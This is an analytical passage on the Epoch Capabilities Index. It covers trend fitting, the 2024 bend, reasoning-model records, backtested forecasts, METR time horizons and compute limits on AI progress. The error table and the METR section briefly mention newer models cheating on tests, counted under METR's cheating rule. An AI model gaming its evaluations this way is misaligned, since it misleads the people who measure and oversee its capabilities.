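Even a correct release date can come well after a model first had its capabilities. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol 13 days before the release date in Epoch AI's table, and OpenAI had already been monitoring internal use. A constant delay would shift the trend line to the right without changing its slope, but a growing delay would make progress look slower than it was. For example, if the delay grew from one month to four over two years in which the record rose by 28 points, the pace measured by release dates would be 14 points a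 year. The gain would have taken only 21 months, so the actual pace would be 16 points a year.

### Scatter and tilt

Errors unrelated to a model's release date mostly scatter the points around the trend line, but errors that grow or shrink over time can tilt it.

| Source of error | Likely effect on the trend |
|---|---|
| Luck in a single run, or unusual test settings for one model | Scatter |
| Better harnesses for new models only | Makes progress look faster |
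| Counting cheating as failure | Makes progress look slower if newer models cheat more |
| Tests that reject correct answers | Makes progress look slower near the ceiling, then causes a jump when someone corrects them |
| Contamination of newer models | Makes progress look faster |
| Differences between developers' test settings | Scatter, unless they change over time |
| Few scores for early models | Scatter in early values, which can tilt the line in either direction because there are few early records |
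| More tests in fields that developers focus on | Makes progress look faster than it is across all fields |
| A wrong release date | Can move a bend or change which models are records |
| Longer internal use before release | Makes progress look slower |

Random error can also change the slope of a trend line fitted to record scores, because the line uses only the highest scores. Suppose several equally good models come out at about the same time, and their ECI values have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With two such models, the higher value is about 0.8 points too high on average. With eight, the highest is about 2.1 points too high. If the number of developers at the frontier grew from two to eight, the record would rise by about 1.3 points on average even if no model were any better.

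## How straight has the frontier line been?

Epoch AI has analysed the shape of the ECI frontier three times. Each time, a line whose slope changed in 2024 fitted the whole period better than a single straight line. The records since September 2024 lie close to a straight line.

### A bend in April 2024

Epoch AI's first analysis covered 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. To cover the period before 2023, Epoch AI relaxed its usual rules and accepted older models with as few as three benchmark scores. Seventeen of the 149 were record models. Epoch AI compared a single straight line fitted to these 17 points with two straight segments that meet at a break.

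Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates for the break in the trend. For each date, it fitted the slopes on both sides together by least squares, then kept the date with the smallest sum of squared errors, 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 afterwards, or 1.85 times as fast.

The bent line accounts for 96.5% of the variance in the records' ECI values (R² = 0.965). That is weak evidence for a bend, because a single straight line through the same points, rising about 11 points a year, accounts for 94%. The bent line typically misses by 2.9 points and the straight line by 3.7.

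A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has more freedom. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) corrects for this by adding a penalty for each number the fit can adjust:

AIC = n × ln(sum of squared errors / n) + 2k

Here n is the number of points and k is the number of adjustable values, two for the straight line and four for the bent one. The straight line scores 48.8 and the bent line 43.6, where lower is better, which corresponds to odds of 13.5 to 1 in favor of the bend. A stricter criterion, the BIC, gives odds of 5.7 to 1. Both figures probably overstate the evidence for the bend somewhat, because they count the date of the break as one adjustable value, even though searching through 5,000 dates gives many chances to find one that happens to fit the noise.

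Epoch AI also drew 2,000 random samples from the data, with replacement, and refitted the lines to each. The bent line had the better AIC in 90% of the samples and the better BIC in about 80%.

| | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Pace before the break (points a year) | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Pace after the break (points a year) | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Speed-up | 1.85 times | 1.3 to 3.1 times |
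| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

So the data support some acceleration, but its size and date are much less certain than the headline figures suggest.

The earlier pace also averages over very different periods. Only five of the 17 records were set before 2024, four of them between December 2021 and March 2022, when the record rose from 104 to 119. It rose by another 7 points in the year to GPT-4, and by less than one point in the year after. The oldest values are very rough. The interval for Gopher, a DeepMind model from December 2021, runs from 82 to 110. Epoch AI advises caution with estimates from before 2023, though it found that leaving those models out did not substantially change its conclusions.

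### Why the break came before reasoning models

The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. The 90% range for the break ends in August 2024, which is also before their release. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes this timing as a sign of a broader shift, in which developers invested more in reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers) and in other work on models after their initial training. On this view, reasoning models were the most visible part of the shift.

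However, Epoch AI's method requires the two segments to meet. If the frontier jumped in September, the fitted line would have to start climbing earlier to reach the new level, so the best-fitting break would come before the jump. That edition also probably misdated Gemini 1.5 Pro, which would move the break even earlier.

The 17 records can't show whether the trend bent in April or jumped in September 2024. Two separate lines, split at September 2024, have a sum of squared errors of about 133, compared with 138 for Epoch AI's bent line. The first line rises 8.3 points a year and the second rises 13.5, with a jump of almost five points between them.

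### Eight curves and four measures

The first analysis didn't test whether progress had sped up gradually instead of at a particular date. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve:

- a single straight line
- two unconnected lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others
- a line with at most one bend
- five smooth curves that can steepen over time, including a quadratic, an exponential and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date

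It fitted them to the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index of results on WeirdML's machine-learning tasks.

Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff, initially June 2024 for the ECI, and measured the error of its predictions for the next six months. Then it added one more observation to the fit and repeated the test. This method, called expanding-window validation, penalises curves that follow the noise in the early data too closely. Epoch AI also measured errors over other periods, but it had decided beforehand that the six-month error would be the main measure.

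Using separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started at a higher level, and their line was two to three times as steep. This description relies partly on hindsight, because nobody could have known before September 2024 to divide the models this way.

A single straight line fit the WeirdML data best. Epoch AI suggests this is because models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working under such limits. WeirdML also had little data from before reasoning models, and the three measures that showed acceleration emphasize mathematics and programming.

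The result did not rule out a gradual acceleration. Epoch AI tested each winning curve by leaving out one observation, or one block of days, at a time and checking whether another curve then did better. Any curve that beat the winner in at least 5% of these checks stayed on the list of best performers. Several of the steepening curves met this threshold, so the report gives no precise growth rate.

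These curves are hard to tell apart over a few years. Suppose four of them pass through 126 at the start of a three-year record, 135 in the middle and 153 at the end.

| Curve | After 2 years 3 months | Six months after the data end | Two years after the data end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two segments with a bend | 144 | 159 | 177 |
| Quadratic | 143 | 161 | 191 |
| Exponential | 142 | 162 | 208 |
| Hyperbola | 142 | 164 | 261 |

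The curves imply very different futures, but within the data they differ by at most two points, which is less than the uncertainty of most ECI values. Six months after the data end, they are five points apart, and there may be only three or four new records by then to help choose between them.

### Separate lines for reasoning models

The third analysis uses ECI values from 1 September 2026 and starts with GPT-4. Epoch AI fitted one line to 13 record-setting reasoning models and another to ten non-reasoning models. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the non-reasoning line by 6. The ten non-reasoning models set records only within their own group, and five of them scored below reasoning models that were already available.

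Epoch AI counted every model up to GPT-4.5, released on 27 February 2025, as non-reasoning, apart from seven named exceptions such as o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It counted every later model as reasoning. This is a simplification, since GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, doesn't reason before answering. But GPT-4.1 scored 137.5, just below GPT-4.5, so it would not have set a record in either group. In its April report, Epoch AI had already warned that the division isn't clear-cut, because developers also began using more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning at about the same time.

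The next table shows how far ten of the 13 reasoning records lie from their trend line. The last column converts each distance into the time the line takes to rise by that amount.

| Model | ECI | Fitted line on that date | Distance | Ahead of or behind the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (September 2024) | 136.6 | 137.3 | −0.7 | 2 weeks behind |
| o1 (December 2024) | 142.7 | 141.0 | +1.6 | 6 weeks ahead |
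| o3 (April 2025) | 147.1 | 145.7 | +1.4 | 5 weeks ahead |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150.0 | 150.1 | −0.1 | On the line |
| GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | 150.3 | 152.4 | −2.2 | 8 weeks behind |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 153.1 | 154.1 | −1.0 | 4 weeks behind |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 155.1 | 155.0 | +0.1 | On the line |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) | 156.2 | 157.1 | −0.9 | 3 weeks behind |
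| GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 161.7 | 160.1 | +1.6 | 6 weeks ahead |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 | 2 weeks ahead |

The 13 records typically fall about one point from the line, which accounts for 98% of the variance in their values. The line also passes through the 90% interval of every record that has one, although only just for o1 and GPT-5 Pro. Measurement error alone could therefore explain the scatter, but the index is also too imprecise to reveal a real lead or delay of a few weeks.

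Epoch AI also drew a band that should contain the next record with 90% probability. It refitted the trend to 500 resampled versions of the index to allow for uncertainty in the line, then added the usual scatter of records around the line. In June 2026 the band ran from 158.9 to 166.9. Those eight points equal almost seven months of progress, so a record could come several months early or late and still fall within the band.

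### How much depends on GPT-4

The non-reasoning records fit their line less well and follow an upward curve. GPT-4 is 3.2 points above the line, the next five models are all below it, and the last four are all above it.

The frontier barely moved for a year after GPT-4. Claude 3 Opus, which took the lead in February 2024, scored only 0.3 points higher than GPT-4. Over the following year, non-reasoning models gained 11 points, from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5.

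The nine records other than GPT-4 lie almost exactly on a line that rises by 10.8 points a year. Including GPT-4 lowers the estimated pace of non-reasoning models from about 11 points a year to 6. Reasoning models progressed more than twice as fast as the lower estimate, but only about 1.3 times as fast as the higher one.

Keeping GPT-4 in the fit is reasonable because it was the best model available and the public record barely rose after it. But if OpenAI was unusually far ahead of its rivals in March 2023, a line that starts there understates how fast the rest of the field was improving. GPT-4's index value is also uncertain by several points in either direction.

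The 11 points are also better evidence for the argument in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* than the estimated date of the break. Models that did no long reasoning were already improving much faster in 2024 than the frontier had in 2023, so part of the change may have begun before reasoning models. The bend in April doesn't prove this.

### Why a line of records looks smooth

A chart of records can look straight even if progress is quite uneven, partly because it shows a running maximum, the highest value so far, which can never fall. At least 20 models in the September edition came out after Claude Fable 5. Their values ranged from 145 to almost 162, but none appears in the trend because none set a record.

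R² is high for almost any series that keeps rising. For example, if seven records come at equal intervals and the steps between them alternate between one point and eight, a straight line through them has an R² of 0.96, about the same as Epoch AI's bent line. A high R² therefore shows that the frontier kept rising, but is weak evidence that it rose at a constant pace.

Combining many benchmarks also hides jumps. Scores on each benchmark follow their own S-curve, and models reach the steep parts of these curves at different times. Competition mathematics scores may rise quickly while research mathematics scores stay near zero, and a year later the reverse may happen. If an index is a simple average of capability estimates from 40 equally informative benchmarks, a new method that adds 30 points on four of them and nothing on the rest would raise the index by only three points.

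The ECI fit can also absorb a jump by adjusting a benchmark's slope. If scores on one benchmark suddenly rise from 10% to 80% between two generations of models, the fit can give that benchmark a steep slope instead of giving the newer models much higher capability. Only a jump on many benchmarks at once would clearly show up in the index. The arrival of reasoning models did show up, with the record rising by 12.7 points between June and December 2024, almost as much as in a normal year since.

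Frequent releases make the steps smaller. A gain of 28 points over two years could come in four steps of seven points or fourteen steps of two. The record rose by 6.0 points from o1-mini to o1, but no later step in the September edition exceeds 3.2 points.

Releasing models more often can make progress appear to accelerate when it hasn't. Suppose developers' best unreleased models improve by a steady 12 points a year. If a new model comes out once a year, the public record is on average six points behind the best unreleased model. If one comes out every month, it is only half a point behind. Switching from yearly to monthly releases would therefore add an extra 5.5 points to the public record, on average, even if the unreleased models improved no faster.

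In its April report, Epoch AI tried to limit such effects by preparing the data in four ways. One version used only models that set a new record, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used a value for every day, with one keeping the value flat between records and the other drawing a straight line from each record to the next. Epoch AI's broad conclusions held in all four versions, so the acceleration is unlikely to come from how releases were counted, but public data cannot show what developers had not yet released.

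### Changes of lead

How often the lead changes is separate from how fast the frontier rises. In July 2026, Epoch AI measured how long each record-setting model had stayed at the top of the index. GPT-4 led for 352 days. The seventeen models that had led since GPT-4 did so for a median of about seven weeks.

| Model | Reached the top | Days at the top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 352 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 98 |
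| o1-mini | September 2024 | 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 61 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 58 |

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* interprets these figures as showing both how long rivals took to match a model that was exceptional when it came out and how much fiercer competition has become since. More competition needn't mean faster progress. If four developers with equally good models take turns releasing updates, the lead will change often even if they all improve slowly.

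Many of the increases that change the lead are also smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of lead, and notes that some periods at the top would be longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

A revision of the index can also change which model leads. In the data for the July analysis, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and the newer Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, but by September Claude Fable 5 was ahead. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that seven newly added benchmarks were feeding into the index, and additions like these can shift close scores.

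### Acceleration, jump or artefact

The change in 2024 could mean that AI began to improve faster and has continued to do so. It could also have been a one-off gain from a new technique, after which progress returned to its earlier pace. The tests themselves could also account for part of the change.

Ho and colleagues favoured the new technique as an explanation, noting that every model that advanced the frontier in their data after October 2024 was a reasoning model. This links the gains to reasoning models but doesn't distinguish a jump from a faster pace, because a better technique could produce either or both.

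Epoch AI's fitted lines can be used to estimate how much of the gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models came from an initial jump and how much from a steeper slope. The line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models in September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. If non-reasoning models had continued to improve at 6 points a year, the gap would have grown to about 18 points by June 2026. The initial jump would then account for about a quarter of the gap, and the steeper slope for the rest.

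If one leaves out GPT-4, the estimated gap in June 2026 is about 11 points, and the jump accounts for nearly half of it. Both calculations are rough because they extend the non-reasoning line well past its last record, in February 2025. Still, they show that the disagreement depends mostly on what one takes to be the normal pace before reasoning models.

The reasoning line is steeper in both calculations, which is hard to explain with a one-off jump alone. But a faster pace can also be temporary. Developers could increase their spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small share of their total computing costs, but they can't keep doing so once it is a large share. If that rapid increase is the main cause of the faster pace, the line should eventually flatten. It had not flattened by June 2026, when the two latest records were both slightly above it.

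The sceptical forum essay discussed earlier suggests that the bends in the ECI and METR's time horizon may both come from joining older tests to newer ones, which have steeper slopes and suit reasoning models. In METR's task set, the join comes after the very short software actions, which make up roughly the easiest quarter of the tasks. Models' total scores began to rise faster at about the point where they had mastered these actions. WeirdML, which showed no acceleration, is a single benchmark with a fairly shallow slope and no such join.

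This explanation fits the pattern across the four measures, but so does the simpler one that reasoning models improved most at mathematics and programming. The first explanation also fits poorly with the scores of models released close together. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o1 came out six days apart in December 2024, and Epoch AI's score for o1 is 7.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 came out ten weeks after o1 but still scored five points lower. Tests that grew steeper over the years could exaggerate these gaps but couldn't create them, since evaluators had much the same benchmarks for all three models. A mix of tests that favours reasoning could still explain part of the difference.

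One check would be to score each model only on benchmarks that predate its release, so that nobody could have designed the tests around that model's strengths. The index would then have fewer scores and wider intervals. Even the essay's author expects the acceleration to be only slightly weaker under this check, but would not take that as proof that it is real, because older benchmarks can also distort the scale.

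## How well have extrapolations predicted later models?

A trend line that fits past records closely may still predict later ones badly. Whoever fits the line can choose its slope, starting date and bends after seeing the data, while a forecaster has to choose them in advance. A backtest fits a rule to early data only and scores it on the rest. This is a stricter test than fitting all the data but a weaker one than forecasting, because the analyst already knows the later results when choosing the rule.

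### A forecast from September 2026

Epoch AI's line for reasoning models is a real forecast only for models released after 1 September 2026, when Epoch AI collected the data. The last record in those data was Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5 in June. No July or August model in the data beat it, so by late August the record was 2.5 points below the line. The line predicts a record's score at release, and the best available model always falls behind a rising line between records, so this gap didn't yet mean the forecast had failed. But the line doesn't predict how long the wait for the next record will be.

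The next table compares the line with three models released since then. Claude Fable 5.1 may have held the record for only two days.

| Model | Trend line on release date | 90% prediction interval | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September) | 165.2 | 161.9 to 170.7 | 164 |
| GPT-6 Astra (3 September) | 165.3 | 162.0 to 170.8 | 166 or 167 at first, later 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (9 November) | 167.9 | 164.4 to 173.9 | 174 |

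Astra scored close to the line, but this was an easy test. The interval for 3 September started at 162.0, below the existing record, so any new record up to eight points higher would have counted as a success. A line rising 8 points a year from June instead of 14 would have given a prediction only 1.4 points lower.

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, about six points above the line and at the very top of the interval. At 14 points a year, the line would not reach that score until April 2027. The score is already five points above the 168.8 projected for 3 December 2026, and it may still be the record on that date. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, second to Claude Fable 5.2 on the company's own index.

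### The scale moved between forecast and result

Epoch AI switched to its Bayesian method five days before Claude Fable 5.2 came out, so the forecast and the result are on slightly different scales. It reports that the change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

The average may hide larger changes among the highest-scoring models. The two anchors limit how far the scores between them can move, but Astra is well above both. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives its score as 166, and by November it was 169. New benchmark results may explain some of that rise. If the whole scale above GPT-5 had stretched by the same proportion, Claude Fable 5.2 would score about 170 on the older scale, only two points above the line and well inside the interval.

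Comparing the two models within the November edition avoids this problem. Claude Fable 5.2 scores five points higher than Astra and came out 67 days later. The trend would have added 2.6 points in that time. The gain is therefore larger than predicted on either scale, but the extra two or three points are within the usual uncertainty in one model's score.

Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, raises another problem with the new scale. Epoch AI caps perfect scores at 99.9%, and the choice of cap matters because the S-curve is so flat there. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, an expected score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability 23 ECI points higher than an expected score of 99%. The fit combines many benchmarks, so a model's final value would move much less, but the effect is greatest for the strongest models, which have the largest number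 of perfect scores.

### Forecasts one could have made earlier

Epoch AI's table of records also allows tests of earlier forecasts. The table below shows what straight lines fitted to different sets of records would have predicted for GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.

| Records used for the line | Points a year | Prediction for GPT-5 (August 2025) | Prediction for Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
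| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.3 | 131.3 | 133.2 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 12.3 | – | 158.5 |
| o1-mini to GPT-5 | 14.0 | – | 162.0 |
| Actual ECI | | 150.0 | 162.5 |

The last line uses only the six reasoning records up to August 2025, but it predicts the next seven, including one released ten months later, with an average error of one point. The largest error is 2.3 points, for GPT-5 Pro. A forecast of no further progress would have been 12.5 points too low by June 2026, so this was a much harder test than the one Astra passed.

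The first line, fitted in early September 2024 just before the first reasoning models came out, would have been 19 points too low eleven months later. The middle line averages over the slow and fast periods, and it was four points too low by June 2026.

These backtests use the values from September 2026, which differ somewhat from those available at the time. A forecaster in August 2025 would also have had to decide that only the eleven months since o1-mini mattered. That was reasonable because reasoning models were clearly new, but one could also have argued for using all the data.

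### What Ho and colleagues predicted

Ho and colleagues ran a similar backtest from September 2024, which they chose as the worst case, and reached a milder conclusion. They found that a straight line would have "slightly underestimated" progress over the following year. Their discussion gives no figure for the error, but they estimate that the rate of progress rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year in spring 2024. A line that continued at the earlier rate would fall behind by another 0.34 units each year, which is about eight ECI points, or seven months of progress at the recent rate. A line fitted to all the data up to September 2024 would do somewhat better because it would include a few months at the faster rate.

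The difference between "slightly" and the 19 points above comes largely from the starting date, because a line that starts with GPT-4 gives a lot of weight to the slow year that followed.

Ho and colleagues' forecast for October 2028 is easier to score because they published it before the results came in. They extended a pace of 0.55 units a year and projected that the best model would then score about 4.4 on their scale, equivalent to an ECI of about 192. They used models released up to 17 November 2025, so Gemini 3 Pro, released the next day, was the first record-setting model they had not seen.

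| Date | Implied by the 4.4 forecast | Record at the time |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 161 | 162.5 |
| September 2026 | 164 | 166 or 167 |
| November 2026 | 166 | 174 |

The forecast was slightly low through the summer and about eight points low in November, though changes in the scale may explain some of the error. If the November score holds up, progress could slow to about nine points a year and the index would still reach 192 by October 2028.

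The uncertainty was larger than the single figure suggests. The 95% interval for the pace ran from 0.45 to 0.67 units a year. Over three years, the two ends of that interval lead to results about 16 ECI points apart, and the interval doesn't account for the possibility that the trend could bend again.

### METR's doubling time

In a 2025 paper, METR estimated that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months (207 days) since 2019. As Ho and colleagues point out, METR also noted that the doubling time might have fallen to four months in 2024, which gave readers two possible forecasts.

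The table starts both from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 56 minutes in February 2025.

| Model | Doubling every 207 days | Doubling every 4 months | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 1.6 hours | 2.4 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 2.3 hours | 4.4 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3.0 hours | 6.7 hours | About 12 hours (5 to 66) |

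The seven-month trend predicted too short a horizon for all three models, and by February 2026 its prediction was below METR's interval. The four-month trend was close for the first two models and within the very wide interval for the third. The larger task set that METR introduced in January 2026 affects only the last estimate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was much the same on the old and new sets.

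METR's later fits gave doubling times of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. These fits describe the faster period after the fact, so they can't count as successful predictions of it. Testing them requires newer models, and METR's measurements have become too imprecise for that. Claude Opus 4.5 had a corrected horizon of 293 minutes. Extrapolating from there with doubling times of 207, 131 and 89 days gives predicted horizons of 10, 16 and 29 hours for July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol came out. Under its usual rule on cheating, METR estimated that model's horizon at 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. All three predictions fall within that interval, although the longest is nearly three times the shortest.

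The two measures can also be used to predict each other. Ho and colleagues found a formula for converting capability on their scale into a time horizon:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

The formula for estimating a model's time horizon from its ECI score was fitted to about 60% of the models with both values and tested on the rest. For newer models, it predicts horizons of 6.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 17 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both predictions are within METR's intervals, but one is about half METR's central estimate and the other is about one and a half times as high. The formula therefore seems to have no consistent bias, though two models are very little evidence.

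### How people have done

People who forecast AI progress can allow for factors beyond the past trend, such as a new technique or a coming chip shortage. Their record is mixed, and before 2025 they mostly underestimated progress.

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, arranged for professional forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. At the time, the best model solved 6.9% of them, and the median forecast for mid-2022 was 12.7%. Google's Minerva had reached 50.3% by then, close to the 52% the forecasters had predicted for 2025.

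Participants in a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute also tended to underestimate AI progress. Experts gave an 8.6% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, gave a 2.3% chance. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025.

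*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in April 2025, by contrast overestimated the pace. The AI Futures Project later graded its own predictions for 2025 and found that measurable quantities had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. For example, it had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score that August was 74.9%. OpenAI's later review of the benchmark suggests that, because the test was faulty, the most a model could fairly score was about 84%, slightly below the prediction.

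There is one direct comparison with the ECI line. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* is a play-money prediction market that copies a question from AI Digest's survey of forecasters. On 19 April 2026, when the record was about 158.6, its odds were as follows:

| Highest ECI at the end of 2026 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 165 | 10% |
| 165 to 170 | 18% |
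| 170 to 175 | 28% |
| 175 to 180 | 26% |
| 180 or more | 19% |

The median was about 174, the same as the record in November. A month earlier, Manifold's odds had implied a median of about 172. Epoch AI's line and the line fitted to records up to GPT-5 both give 169.9 for the end of the year. Traders therefore expected faster progress than the trend, and they have been closer so far. They were also betting on the scale Epoch AI would be using in December, so revisions to the scale count in the result. One question is far too few to show that traders generally predict better than the line.

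Cotra of METR said in the title of her essay on the February results that she had underestimated AI capabilities again. Forecasts based on the seven-month trend were also too low, so people who know the data well can evidently make the same error.

### Why single benchmarks are harder

Steinhardt's forecasters had a harder job than someone extrapolating the ECI. On the steep part of a benchmark's S-curve, a small error in timing can produce a large error in the predicted score. If a forecaster expects a model to score 50% on ARC-AGI and the model turns out to be three ECI points stronger, its expected score is 65%. At ECI 165, the same three-point difference would change the expected score by less than one percentage point. In 2021, MATH was at the bottom of its curve, where past scores are little help in predicting when the climb will start.

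In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI predicted models' scores from the computing power used to train them, extrapolating to models trained with ten times as much. The typical error was 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks, and 18 points for individual tasks. The average is easier to predict because some tasks improve earlier than expected and others later, so the errors partly cancel out.

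Owen's distinction between averages and single tasks has held up better than forecasting from training compute alone. A forecast based mainly on size would have ranked GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model at release, above the earlier o1, but it ranked below.

An aggregate also predicts other measurements better than most single tests do. Ho and colleagues' capability scores predicted METR's time horizons with an R² of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for GPQA Diamond scores and a median of 0.62 across the 18 benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath had the highest R², 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon. The R² for SWE-bench Verified was negative, meaning its predictions were worse than guessing the average horizon for every model.

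A forecaster may be right that the frontier will gain 14 points on the index next year without knowing whether models will improve most at mathematics, coding or something else. The index is easier to forecast than a single benchmark partly because Epoch AI adds harder benchmarks as models near the top scores on old ones, which keeps the index from flattening. Anyone forecasting MATH scores over ten years would have had to predict both how fast they would rise and when they would level off.

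### Two or three tests, not nine

At least eight models have set records since Ho and colleagues' data ended, but they aren't independent tests of the trend. Four are updates within OpenAI's GPT-5 series, each building on the last. A record can also only be higher than the one before it, so if one model lands above the trend line, the next probably will too.

There have been three periods in which the trend could have gone wrong, and it makes more sense to count these than individual forecasts. In the first, when reasoning models arrived in late 2024, straight-line extrapolations failed. In the second, the year from August 2025, a line through the first reasoning models predicted ECI scores very well. METR's four-month trend also did fairly well that year, but this is hardly a separate success because METR measured many of the same models. The third period began with Claude Fable 5.2 in November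 2026, and only one score is available so far.

Of the three tests, one failed, one succeeded, and one is still open. This record supports extrapolating the trend a few months ahead, as long as developers keep improving models in much the same way. It doesn't give comparable support to a forecast three years ahead, because a single change in the trend's slope made the forecast from 2024 wrong in less than a year.

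### What could keep the line going

With so few tests, the case for a longer forecast depends on what drives the trend. Ho and colleagues offer a way to separate the effect of training compute from that of better algorithms. In three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one method at several sizes, capability rose by about 0.168 units for every unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units, or about nine ECI points. They also estimate that better algorithms add 0.3 units, or about seven points, a year with no extra compute.

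Frontier models improved by 0.55 units a year in total, which leaves 0.25 units attributable to compute. This implies that their training compute was growing about 4.5-fold a year. The same figures can be used to estimate how much the pace would fall if compute growth slowed.

| Yearly growth in training compute | ECI points from compute | ECI points from algorithms | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
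| 4.5-fold | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| 2.5-fold | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| None | 0 | 7 | 7 |

So a severe slowdown in compute growth would slow the trend, but even a complete stop would only halve its pace. This conclusion is fragile because estimates of the gain from algorithms alone range from 2 to 12 points a year, and all three Llama families predate reasoning models. Developers also need chips to find better algorithms, so slower compute growth might slow algorithmic progress too.

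Growth in the supply of chips has already slowed. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. It sees some signs of a further slowdown, but these aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. Yet the ECI has risen faster since 2024 than it did before. For a time, developers can give their best models a larger share of the available chips or get more out of each one. The slowdown in supply may therefore take years to affect the index, or other gains may outweigh it.

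Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) gives a reason to expect the compute supply to become harder to expand. AI developers started with resources that other industries had built up. Huge amounts of text were already digital, and factories making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, could switch to AI chips. This helped AI computing capacity grow a thousandfold from the beginning of 2022, according to the essay. Once AI uses most of the available factory capacity, further growth requires new factories, which take years to build, as do the power stations and grid connections that new data centres need.

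Money may also become a limit. In June, Epoch AI projected that the largest cloud companies' capital spending would overtake the cash from their operations by the end of 2026. After that, the companies could keep increasing spending faster than income only by borrowing or raising money from investors.

AI could offset some of these limits by speeding up research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi reports that METR estimates AI has sped up AI research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9.

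Compute for reinforcement learning can grow faster than total training compute only until it makes up the whole total. Suppose a developer devotes 1% of its training compute to reinforcement learning and increases that amount tenfold each year, while total compute grows 2.5-fold. The share rises to 4% after one year, 16% after two and 64% after three. In the fourth year, compute for reinforcement learning can grow at most about fourfold, even if the developer does no other training, and after that it can grow only as fast as the total. Developers rarely publish these shares, so outsiders can't tell how long this faster growth can last.

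## Has progress sped up again since late 2025, and could an index show it?

A shortage of chips or money could slow progress, but AI systems that help with research could speed it up. METR thinks this speedup has probably begun at Anthropic. In November 2026, it estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. The best public models showed no such speedup up to September. Whether that counts against METR's estimate depends on how quickly an index would show a change of pace.

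### How soon an index would notice

Ho and colleagues studied this with simulated data, for which they knew the right answer. They created models whose capability rose along a straight line that suddenly steepened, and benchmarks that grew harder at a constant rate. From these they generated noisy benchmark scores, and they gave their method only the scores. They then fitted a line with one bend to the estimated capabilities of the frontier models, without specifying when the bend occurred. They counted a detection if the slope after the bend was steeper than the slope before it by more than a set factor.

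With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, and an eightfold acceleration hardly any sooner. Noise affected detection time far more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising it from half the moderate level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was also 27% faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter of them did, so an acceleration at a single company could take longer to detect.

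When the invented data contained no acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and length of the data. Suppose the chance that the pace has doubled is 20%, and the method never misses a real doubling. In 100 such cases, it would raise 20 correct alarms and about 30 false ones, so about 40% of its alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

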